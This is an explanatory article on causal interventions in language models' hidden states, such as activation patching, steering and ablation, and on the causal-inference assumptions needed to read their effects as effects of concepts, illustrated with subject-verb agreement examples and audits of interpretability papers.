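# Causal interventions on the hidden representations of language models, and the assumptions behind them

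## What does it mean to intervene on a language model's hidden state?

In a causal intervention on a hidden representation, a researcher changes some of the numbers that a trained language model computes between its input and its output, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the new output with the old one. Researchers usually do this to learn whether the model relies on some concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the sentiment of a review or the harmfulness of a request. These experiments are the main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls them the field's "backbone".

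Anyone with full access to the model can measure exactly how much an intervention changes its output. It is harder to determine whether the concept caused that change, and most of the disputes in this literature are about that question.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers (768 of them in the base version of BERT, a much-studied model from 2018). These numbers are the model's activations. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. If hˡ is the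 vector at one token position after layer l, aˡ what attention adds and mˡ what the MLP adds, then

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state is its value at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

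The residual stream is an attractive place to intervene because it is a bottleneck. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) points out that information from the input must be present in the stream, at some token position, in every layer it passes through on its way to the output. If a model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose a verb, the hidden states of each layer in between must encode that number, though possibly spread over several positions.

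The equations above also make the model a causal graph. In causal inference, a structural causal model is a set of variables, with functions that compute each variable from its parents, starting from some external conditions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe transformers in these terms. The input text supplies the external conditions, and every activation and output is a variable with a known function. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. The variables downstream are then computed as usual from the new value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a hard intervention, and stress that researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a network with a precision that nobody has for brains, economies or the weather.

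McGrath and colleagues remark that studying a language model is close to the reverse of the usual situation in causal research. An epidemiologist has variables with clear meanings (smoking, age, disease) and has to infer how they are connected. Someone studying a language model knows all the connections and can read or set any node, but the nodes have no predefined meanings.

### An example from grammar

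One sentence will serve as the example throughout. It comes from Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*:

> the boy with the keys [MASK] the door

The capitalised word is a placeholder for a missing word, which BERT has learned to fill in from the words on both sides. The subject is singular, so the right verb is "opens"; with "the boys" it would be "open". An edit should change the number of the subject, which is the target concept, without changing the number of the nearby noun "keys", which is a non-target concept. This is a convenient test because only the subject's number matters for the verb in English, so the correct behaviour is known in advance, and because the plural noun next to the blank could mislead the model. Canby and colleagues took such sentences from a collection of more than a million drawn from Wikipedia, and edited the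 hidden state at the position of the missing word.

GPT-style models predict the next word using only the words before it. For these models, Arora and colleagues use fragments such as "The author near the senators", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are".

### Why finding a concept does not show that the model uses it

Before researchers edited hidden states, they mostly probed them by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from the states. To probe BERT for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, one would run it on thousands of sentences, collect the hidden state at the missing word in each, label each state with the number of the subject, and fit a linear classifier to the labeled states. If the probe does well on new sentences, the subject's number can be decoded from the state.

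A high score can mislead because the probe is itself trained, and may do well by memorising which words go with which label. Control tasks guard against this by assigning random labels to word types and checking that the probe does badly on them, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. A more serious problem, which such checks don't rule out, is that information can be present in a state without any later layer using it. "Decodability is a property of a reader", as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) puts it, and the probe is a different reader from the rest of the network.

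A successful probe may reveal little about where a model uses information. In an early example, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for where it stored the relation between two key words, for instance that every pug is a dog. They probed 36 places in the network and could decode the relation with high accuracy at 34 of them, but the model might use it at any of these places or at none.

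In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that matter to a linear probe for truth also affect a model's answers. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had to answer True or False to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, and deleted small sets of those features. Deleting features that both mattered to the probe and strongly influenced the output flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. Some of this contrast is built in, since the researchers picked the effective features partly for their influence on the output. The contrast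 also shrank, to 12 against 8.5 per cent, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other. Still, close alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features changed the answer.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations in Qwen3 14B could often be decoded, but the directions found had only weak control over the model's predictions. A state can also affect a model's output even when a probe fails to decode it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such states in the middle layers of image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from these states, but swapping them changed the model's answer.

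### The basic edits

Intervening on a hidden state means changing it and seeing what happens. Most methods are variants of a few simple operations. Below, h_b is the hidden state at the missing word in the base sentence, "the boy with the keys…", and h_s is the state at the same layer and position in a source sentence, "the boys with the keys…". A direction, v, is a vector of length one.

As a toy example, suppose each hidden state has only two coordinates. The first is negative for a singular subject and positive for a plural one, and the second encodes everything else. Let h_b = (−3, 1), h_s = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), and let the average state over many sentences be (0, 1.5).

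| Edit | New value of the state | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | h_s | (3, 2) |
| Subspace interchange | h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) | (3, 1) |
| Removal of one direction | h_b − vvᵀh_b | (0, 1) |
| Steering, with α = 4 | h_b + αv | (1, 1) |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | average state | (0, 1.5) |

**Whole-state patching** copies the entire state from one run into another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), one runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of some component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling the location. In the grammar example, one puts the state from the "boys" sentence into the "boy" sentence and checks whether "opens"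 becomes "open". If it does, the difference between the two sentences had reached the missing word by that layer. The swap also copies everything else in the state, which is why the second number in the toy case changes too. After the last layer, the swap always succeeds, because the prediction at that position depends only on the copied state.

**Subspace interchange** copies only part of the state. The columns of the matrix P are k perpendicular directions of length one, and multiplying a vector by PPᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace they span. The edited state matches the source within that subspace and the base in all directions perpendicular to it. With a single direction v, the formula becomes h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v. When k equals the number of entries in the state, the edit is the same as whole-state patching. In the example, if the subspace is the right one, the edit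 should copy the plural of "boys" and leave the rest of the sentence's information unchanged. Researchers take the directions from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average singular and average plural states, or learn them by gradient descent, as in distributed alignment search.

The effect of a one-direction swap depends on the direction chosen. Arora and colleagues tried such swaps on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia 6.9B, taking the best token position in each layer. Swapping along the difference of averages shifted the log odds towards the source sentence's continuation by 2.9 on average, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Whole and partial swaps are both called interchange interventions or activation patching.

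**Removing a direction** sets the state's component along v to zero. In the example, this erases the subject's number without making it plural, so we would expect the preference for "opens" over "open" to weaken and perhaps vanish, but not to become a strong preference for "open". Removing several directions at once works the same way, with PPᵀ in place of vvᵀ.

**Steering** adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state, with the strength set by α. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical way to compute v, which is to subtract the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on prompts the model should refuse, then rescale the difference to length one. In the example, v would point from the singular average to the plural one, and adding it should make "open" more likely. Unlike an interchange, steering makes the same change whatever the current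 state is. The same addition that moves the toy "boy" state to (1, 1) would move the "boys" state from (3, 2) to (7, 2), which is further in the plural direction than either original state.

Steering a hidden state may also change nothing, and it is then hard to say why. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, the researchers moved states by 0.4 times their length along the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a different answer. None of 400 answers changed. At other positions the intervention changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was working. They had decided beforehand that failing this check would void the experiment, and they drew no conclusion in either direction.

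**Ablation** overwrites activations with an uninformative value to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest choice is zero, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) prefers the average over a dataset because zero has no special meaning for most activations. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), using the average deletes the information that varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. If the dataset has equal numbers of sentences with singular and plural subjects, the averaged state at the missing word loses the subject's number but may well still indicate that a verb belongs there. If all the subjects are singular, the averaged state keeps the singular, and the experiment no longer tests the effect of removing number. Resample ablation instead takes the value from another input, which makes it an interchange with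 a less carefully matched source. In practice, researchers often ablate a single component's contribution to the stream, such as aˡ or mˡ, because overwriting a whole hidden state destroys so much information at once.

### Potential outcomes, total effects and indirect effects

The terms for describing what such edits do come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues,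 2021) then applied mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement. Also in 2020, Geiger and colleagues defined the interchange intervention, which swaps hidden states between examples. After their probes proved inconclusive, they made about seven million swaps at one place in BERT, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. On four subsets of the 2,678 examples, the largest with 98 members, the output changed exactly as a simple algorithm for the task predicted. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the current wave of work to 2017 and 2018, when Giulianelli and co-workers, among others, used a probe's gradients to alter a network's activations.

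The basic notation is do(X = x), which means setting the variable X to the value x by outside action, as opposed to merely observing that it has that value. The potential outcome Y_x(u) is the value that the outcome Y would take in situation u under do(X = x). In the example, X is the number of the subject word in the text, u is the rest of the sentence, and Y can be the log odds of "open" against "opens". Then Y_singular(u) is the model's preference after "the boy" and Y_plural(u) its preference after "the boys". The total effect of changing the input is the difference:

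total effect = Y_plural(u) − Y_singular(u)

Researchers can run a language model on both the original sentence and an altered one, and observe both outcomes. In a drug trial, a patient either takes the drug or does not, so they have to estimate the other outcome from other patients. In one example, Vig and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that". It assigned a probability of 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

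The indirect effect is the share that passes through one place in the network. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, explains the idea with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. To isolate that route, withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. For the language model, let H be the hidden state at the chosen place and H_plural(u) the value it takes when the subject is plural. Then:

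indirect effect = Y_singular(u; do(H = H_plural(u))) − Y_singular(u)

In whole-state patching, the model reads a base sentence containing "the boy", but we replace its hidden state at one chosen place with the state from a source sentence containing "the boys". The resulting change in the output is the indirect effect. Pearl thought that experiments on people could seldom measure this effect, because doing so requires knowing how the same person would behave both with and without treatment. We can measure it in a language model by running the model a second time. Suppose the log odds of "open" are −4 in the base sentence, 5 in the source sentence and 2 after the patch. The total effect is then 5 − (−4) = 9, and the indirect effect is 2 − (−4) = 6.

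The direct effect is the effect of changing the text by routes other than H. To measure it, we change the text to "the boys" while holding H at its value from "the boy". In a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, so the direct effect may not equal the remaining 3. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly added up to the total for gender bias, which surprised them.

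Papers use these terms differently. McGrath and colleagues use "total effect" for the full consequence of changing an internal activation, while here it means the effect of changing the input. Others call any change in output after an edit an indirect effect, as Mueller (2024) does for activation patching in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. That term fits well when the new value comes from a matched sentence, but less well after a zero ablation, because changing "boy" to "boys" may never produce a state of zeros.

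The do-notation can make an experiment look more precise than it was. Canby and colleagues write do(Z = Pl) for an edit meant to make the subject plural in BERT's hidden state. The computer actually carries out do(H = h′), which sets the hidden state H to a particular vector h′. The model's causal graph has a node for each component of H but none for whether the subject is singular or plural, so treating an edit to the state as an intervention on the concept requires an assumption about how the two are related.

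## What must be assumed before an edit's effect can be called the effect of a concept?

Measuring the effect of do(H = h′) takes almost no assumptions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that the only randomness comes from the choice of inputs and edits. Once we fix both, running the model with and without the edit gives the edit's exact effect on that input.

In medicine, the same comparison takes careful design. If doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, severity affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the drug may look harmful when it is not. Randomised trials remove that hidden common cause on average. An edit removes it in every run, because the researcher's code sets the state regardless of what the earlier layers computed, and the two runs share the same prompt and weights. One run also does not affect another, whereas a vaccinated patient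 may protect the neighbours. It remains uncertain whether the effect would be similar on prompts that nobody tried.

Some papers claim little more than this. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) looks for features that accompany successful reasoning in a language with plenty of training data, then switches on the matching directions while the model reasons in a language with little. It uses three criteria that anyone with the model can check: a set of features is sufficient if switching it on improves reasoning in the second language, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in the first, and specific if matched random features lack the effect.

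### From activations to concepts

Most researchers want to conclude something stronger, for instance that the model chooses the verb by the number of the subject. Write h for the original hidden state, and suppose there is a state h* that differs from h only in that the subject is plural. As before, Y is the log odds of "open" against "opens". Then

effect of the edit = Y(do(H = h′)) − Y

effect of the concept = Y(do(H = h*)) − Y

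We know h′ because we chose it, but nobody knows h*, or even whether exactly one such state exists. The two effects are equal if h′ is h*, or if the later layers turn both states into the same output. A researcher who reports the effect of the edit as the effect of the concept assumes that at least one of these conditions holds.

People who study how texts affect human readers face a similar problem. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of a quality readers perceive in a document from the effect of the label an analyst gives the document, since documents with different labels may also differ in other ways.

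Philosophers had worked out what a clean manipulation requires before anyone edited a transformer. The best-known conditions are James Woodward's from 2003, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. Suppose we want to learn whether X causes Y by doing something, I, to X. Then I counts as an intervention only if:

1. I alone determines X and overrides its usual causes.
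2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. Patients recover because they received a pill, whatever it contained, so the trial shows a link between taking the drug and recovering even if the drug does nothing.

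An edit meets all four conditions by construction when X is the hidden state, but only the third is guaranteed to hold when X is the subject's grammatical number. The edit may leave traces of the singular, or it may change the verb through something other than the subject's number, much as the pill does.

*The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (Scheines, 2005) calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it affects both X and Y, or both X and some other cause of Y. If the intervention also changes a known variable Z that influences Y, we can check whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same Z. If it affects Y directly, Scheines considers the problem fatal to causal inference. When an edit also changes the number of "keys", the problem is recoverable as long as we measure that number.

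A further difficulty is that a concept such as the subject's number is a property of the hidden state's 768 entries, not a separate cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, discuss the general case using the mimosa, a plant that moves when touched. Nobody can make the plant move without changing the cells whose collapse makes up the movement, so every intervention on the whole plant is fat-handed in the literal sense. Woodward later revised the theory to exempt such cases. For hidden states, this means we can't require an edit to change the subject's number and nothing else. We can require it to leave other concepts alone, but then whether it passes depends on which concepts we list and test.

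### Seven assumptions

Different authors ask for different things, and the field has no standard list. The seven assumptions below cover most of what they ask for.

The manipulation must be **well defined**, meaning that every way of making the subject plural has the same effect on the verb. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong otherwise. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only about total cholesterol. High LDL with low HDL gives a medium total and an 80 per cent risk of heart disease, while low LDL with high HDL gives the same total and a 10 per cent risk. The average risk in this imaginary population is about 48 per cent, so bringing people to a medium total could help or harm them. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would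 produce one figure with no sign that the figure depended on the particular diet or drug in the trial.

Many hidden states count as having a plural subject, just as many mixtures of HDL and LDL count as a medium total cholesterol. In the agreement example, two edits might both make a probe output "plural" while only one changes the verb. This ambiguity can be harmless for one outcome but not for another. If only total cholesterol mattered for heart disease, every mixture with a medium total would carry the same risk, but the mixtures could still differ in their effect on some other disease. Similarly, "make the subject plural" might be well defined for the verb but ambiguous for a pronoun later in the text.

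In causal inference, this is the assumption of no hidden versions of treatment. *The Confounder Trap* states it together with the assumption that units do not interfere with one another, which holds automatically for separate runs of a model. A rigorous general definition of a well-defined intervention may not be attainable, according to *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, so researchers have to argue case by case that an intervention is well defined.

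Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, make a related argument about prompts. Rewording a medical question to change the patient's gender also changes other features of the text, so they call such an edit a compound treatment. On 919 medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1 per cent, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of sensitivity to gender. They then reanalysed a benchmark on which earlier researchers had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant when they compared the edits with paraphrases. The same procedure still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

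Those experiments changed prompts, not activations, but many edits to hidden states have the same problem because researchers take source states and steering vectors from contrasting prompts. A state from a "boys" sentence reflects a different word as well as a different grammatical number. A comparable control would be to swap in a state from another singular sentence, such as one about "the lad", and measure how far the verb preference moves when the number stays the same.

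The edit must be **complete**, meaning that it changes the target concept fully. The term comes from Canby and colleagues, and Woodward's first condition is the same. Scheines calls an intervention ideal if it totally determines its target. In a trial of St John's wort for depression, the coin toss that assigns the treatment must determine what patients take, however much they like alternative medicine. Doctors call it non-compliance when patients don't take what they were assigned. In the agreement example, an incomplete edit moves the state halfway towards the plural, and the model still gives "opens" the higher probability even though it does rely on the subject's number. Scheines points out that in a linear system one can correct for this by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the target. If the edit moved number halfway and the log odds by 3, a full edit would move the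 log odds by 6. Transformers are not linear, so estimating the effect of a full edit from a partial one is unreliable.

The edit must also be **selective**, leaving non-target concepts unchanged. Canby and colleagues pair selectivity with completeness, and it corresponds to Woodward's second and fourth conditions. It is closely related to the exclusion restriction in economics, which is the assumption that a treatment affects the outcome only by the intended route. This assumption fails if the edit also strengthens the plural of "keys" and part of the new preference for "open" comes from that noun. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) considers steering as a way to produce texts for experiments, and concedes that perfect selectivity may be unrealistic because steering towards one concept probably shifts related features too. *Superposition Without Interference?*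 (2026) tries to make isolated edits easier by making a model's features almost perpendicular. Its guiding principle is that a change in one causal mechanism should not influence any other.

The edited state should lie in the **natural support**, the set of states that the model produces on real inputs. Causal inference has a similar assumption, called positivity or overlap, that every kind of subject has some chance of receiving each treatment. If no pregnant women took a drug, the data cannot show its effect on them. In the agreement example, steering might push the "boy" state further in the plural direction than any real sentence does. The model may then predict "open", but we have learned how it responds to a state that real inputs do not produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about such states.

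This requirement is in tension with selectivity. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* explains that a complete numerical description of a text already determines how strongly the text expresses the concept. Among texts with the same description, the chance of "treatment" is either 0 or 1, so treated texts can't be compared with untreated ones. The same problem arises for a hidden state from which we can read the subject's number. No two natural states have identical entries but differ in number, so "hold everything else fixed", taken literally, excludes every natural state. Researchers therefore have to decide what to hold fixed and what to let vary.

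Some theories of causation do not require natural values. Spirtes and Scheines allow manipulations to values that never occur in the population, and we can ask what the network would compute from any vector. The requirement matters when we want to know how the model processes ordinary text.

The effect should also run through **the mechanism the model normally uses**. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites earlier findings that patching a subspace can flip a model's behaviour through a direction the unedited model does not use, and that the usual checks for sufficiency and necessity don't detect this. The nearest idea in causal inference is what Judea Pearl, following the econometricians, calls autonomy, which means that one mechanism can be disturbed without changing the others. An edit does leave the equations of the later layers unchanged,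 but it can activate parts of those equations that made no difference on ordinary inputs. For example, the verb might change from "opens" to "open" through a circuit that never responds to the subject's number in real sentences.

We must assume that the rest of the network **does not compensate** for the edit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* also notes that when a researcher ablates one component, later components can make up for the loss. The measured effect then partly reflects their compensation. Suppose we remove the subject's grammatical number from the state at one layer, and an attention head in the next layer copies it again from the word "boy". The model still gives "opens" a higher probability than "open", and we might wrongly conclude that the number in the edited state did not matter.

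Causal inference has a similar assumption called faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel and make a real cause look irrelevant. Spirtes and Scheines defend it partly by arguing that, in many families of models, influences cancel exactly only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because training does not pick the weights at random and may systematically produce backup mechanisms.

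The last assumption is that the concept has **the form the method presupposes**. Removing one direction makes sense if the model encodes the subject's number along one direction. If the model uses three directions, or a curved surface, the edit leaves much of the information about number in place and the verb may not change. An incomplete edit has the same result, but here a more accurate estimate of the one direction won't fix the problem. Statisticians call this misspecification, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

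### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Even an edit that met all seven assumptions would answer only some questions. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say researchers should first name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. Researchers should then ask which hypotheses they cannot distinguish with the evidence. The paper calls a set of such hypotheses an equivalence class, and illustrates it with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings and weighing them will never show which is which, but testing them with a magnet will. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has one value throughout the class and different values in different classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the true hypothesis,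 but not which hypothesis in that class is true.

Suppose a researcher learns a "number direction" from pairs such as "the boy with the key" and "the boys with the keys". Both nouns change number together, so the researcher can't tell from these pairs whether the direction encodes the subject's number or the number of both nouns. Adding more pairs of the same kind, however many, would not help, but a few sentences with "the boys with the key" could, because the two nouns differ in number.

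Pearl's "causal ladder" has three rungs, each for a different kind of question, and evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply the rungs to refusal, using the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the hidden state predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
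| Intervention | Does setting the state to a new value change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the jailbreak worked, what change of state would have caused a refusal? | This edit would have caused a refusal in this run | The same edit works on other prompts |

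Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too strong for claims about edits to activations. The model is deterministic, so we can rerun it on the prompt where the jailbreak worked, apply the edit and see whether it refuses. Their example of a necessity claim is that the output on a particular prompt would have been different with certain components set to zero. Taken literally, this can be checked with a single ablation. But rerunning the model does not show what it would have done if the state had encoded the request as harmful and everything else had stayed the same. That counterfactual is about the concept, and checking it requires the unknown state h*.

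Joshi and colleagues illustrate the gap with steering. Suppose a model refuses more often as researchers steer it more strongly along a vector v. This identifies how the output distribution depends on steering strength. The usual conclusion, that the model "has a refusal variable", adds the claim that v corresponds to something the model itself uses to determine whether to refuse. But v may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work as well. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that v has the same effect with other kinds of prompt, that its effect is specific, and ideally that edits along v combine with the model's other computations as a simple causal model predicts.

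In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. That figure depends on how they assigned common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs. They acknowledge that authors may use these words by convention, without intending the stronger meaning.

### How often do papers state their assumptions?

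Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions themselves. Their model is econometrics, where disputes over causal claims never went away but authors now routinely say what their claims depend on. They list assumptions for four families of methods:

| Method | What a causal claim assumes, according to Lin and Liu |
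|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for all causal pathways; the patch activates no dormant parallel circuit; the output measure reflects the property of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features and not an arbitrary rotation of them; the features do not split into simpler ones; each stands for a single concept; no causally relevant feature is missing |
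| Causal abstraction | The match between the network and the simpler algorithm survives intervention; the search finds real matches and not statistical artefacts |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept |

The list overlaps only partly with the seven assumptions above. It covers completeness, dormant pathways and the form of the encoding, but not whether the edited state is one the model would produce, or whether different ways of changing the concept have the same effect. Canby and colleagues name completeness and selectivity, while Yang and colleagues are concerned with different versions of one treatment. The vocabulary also varies. Canby and colleagues use "completeness" for how fully an edit changes a concept, while Lin and Liu use "circuit completeness" for whether a set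 of components includes every causal route. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the lack of a common lexicon in research on interventions as a problem.

Lin and Liu then audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them and four stated none. Five treated a validation measure, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other two papers, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, clearly separated them. Both are mainly about how such measures fail.

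An extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated section on assumptions, but this adds little evidence, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, which cannot show whether the main text contains such a section. Lin and Liu fairly describe the extension as a check on the part of a paper that readers see first. The only evidence about full texts is still the ten papers, which they chose deliberately rather than at random and which a single person coded.

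Another weakness of the extension is that its coders agreed on only 57 per cent of papers about how fully the assumptions were disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed somewhat more on whether a paper substituted validation for identification, with a kappa of 0.43. The count of such papers was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu say the exact figures are sensitive to the coding rules, and they make no claim about how common the practice is in the field. The audit is good evidence that prominent papers have left their assumptions partly or wholly implicit, but it can't reliably establish what percentage of papers do so.

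Researchers can state their assumptions, as Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* for models that fly simulated aircraft, drive a simulated car and classify birds. They attach a new output stage to a trained network, so that the input can reach the new output only through a set of labelled concept vectors. This design ensures that no hidden factor influences both the concept vectors and the output. They state that the effects they measure belong to this added stage. This means they explain a model built to satisfy the assumptions, whereas most interpretability researchers want to explain one that already exists.

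Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, number the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they failed. They admit that sections written this way could become boilerplate.

### Does a method that works need these assumptions?

Some researchers doubt that they need any of these assumptions. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose judging interpretability by success on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would bring progress on some ultimate goal. Lin and Liu consider the similar view that the field is engineering and not causal science. They answer that engineers are free to describe their results without causal vocabulary, and that the demand for assumptions doesn't apply if they do.

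A developer who wants a steering vector to increase refusals can measure refusals on fresh harmful prompts, and on harmless ones to check for damage, without knowing whether the vector encodes harmfulness. Joshi and colleagues accept that methods without any guarantee have had real successes, including steering vectors that induce refusal. They also say that steering may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating an individual element.

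Their objection is that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt, steering vectors that failed outside the conditions they were tuned for, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. If we knew which assumption a method relied on, they argue, we could predict where it would fail. This is plausible, but they have yet to show it. Other researchers found the failures they cite by testing, and they leave testing their own framework's predictions to future work. So far, new tests of the kind the pragmatists favour have a better record of finding where an edit stops working.

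Such tests provide much weaker support for claims about concepts. A vector might increase refusals because it encodes harmfulness, or because it makes every request look unfamiliar and the model refuses unfamiliar requests. In either case, the vector could pass the same test on harmful prompts. Testing harmless but unfamiliar requests would help distinguish the two explanations, but a researcher would include those only after asking what else the vector might be changing.

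## How do confounding and off-target effects enter, and how are they defined?

An edit intended for one concept may change the output through another. Papers on steering tend to call every such change a side effect, but the term covers three different phenomena. The grammar example, where the target is the number of the subject in "the boy with the keys", helps distinguish them.

**Confounding** occurs when the property a researcher wants to isolate is correlated with another property in the data. Suppose a researcher uses the difference between the average hidden states for plural-subject and singular-subject sentences as a steering vector. If the plural-subject sentences also tend to have a plural noun next to the verb, the vector also contains some information about that noun's number.

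An **off-target effect** is the part of an edit's effect on the output that comes from changing something other than the target. A confounded vector has off-target effects. A vector computed from perfectly balanced sentences may also have them if the model stores the grammatical number of the two nouns along overlapping directions.

Finally, the change may be a real **consequence** of the target, in which case it isn't an error. If the text continues, a plural subject makes "they" more likely, and "they" in turn takes a plural verb. This route is part of the total effect of the subject's number on that later verb, but not of the isolated effect, which is the effect of changing the subject's number while everything else stays the same.

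### Two concepts in two dimensions

Let C be 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let D be the same for the nearby noun. Suppose the hidden state has only two entries:

h = C·u + D·v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

The output y is again the log odds of "open" against "opens", and the rest of the network computes it as y = w·h with w = (2, −0.25). Since w·u = 2 and w·v = 1, this comes to

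y = 2C + D

This imaginary model relies mostly on the subject, but the nearby noun partly misleads it. In the researcher's 100 sentences, each noun is singular in 50 and plural in 50. C and D have a correlation of 0.6, so the two nouns agree in number in 80 sentences.

| | Nearby noun plural (D = 1) | Nearby noun singular (D = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject plural (C = 1) | 40 sentences, y = 3 | 10 sentences, y = 1 |
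| Subject singular (C = −1) | 10 sentences, y = −1 | 40 sentences, y = −3 |

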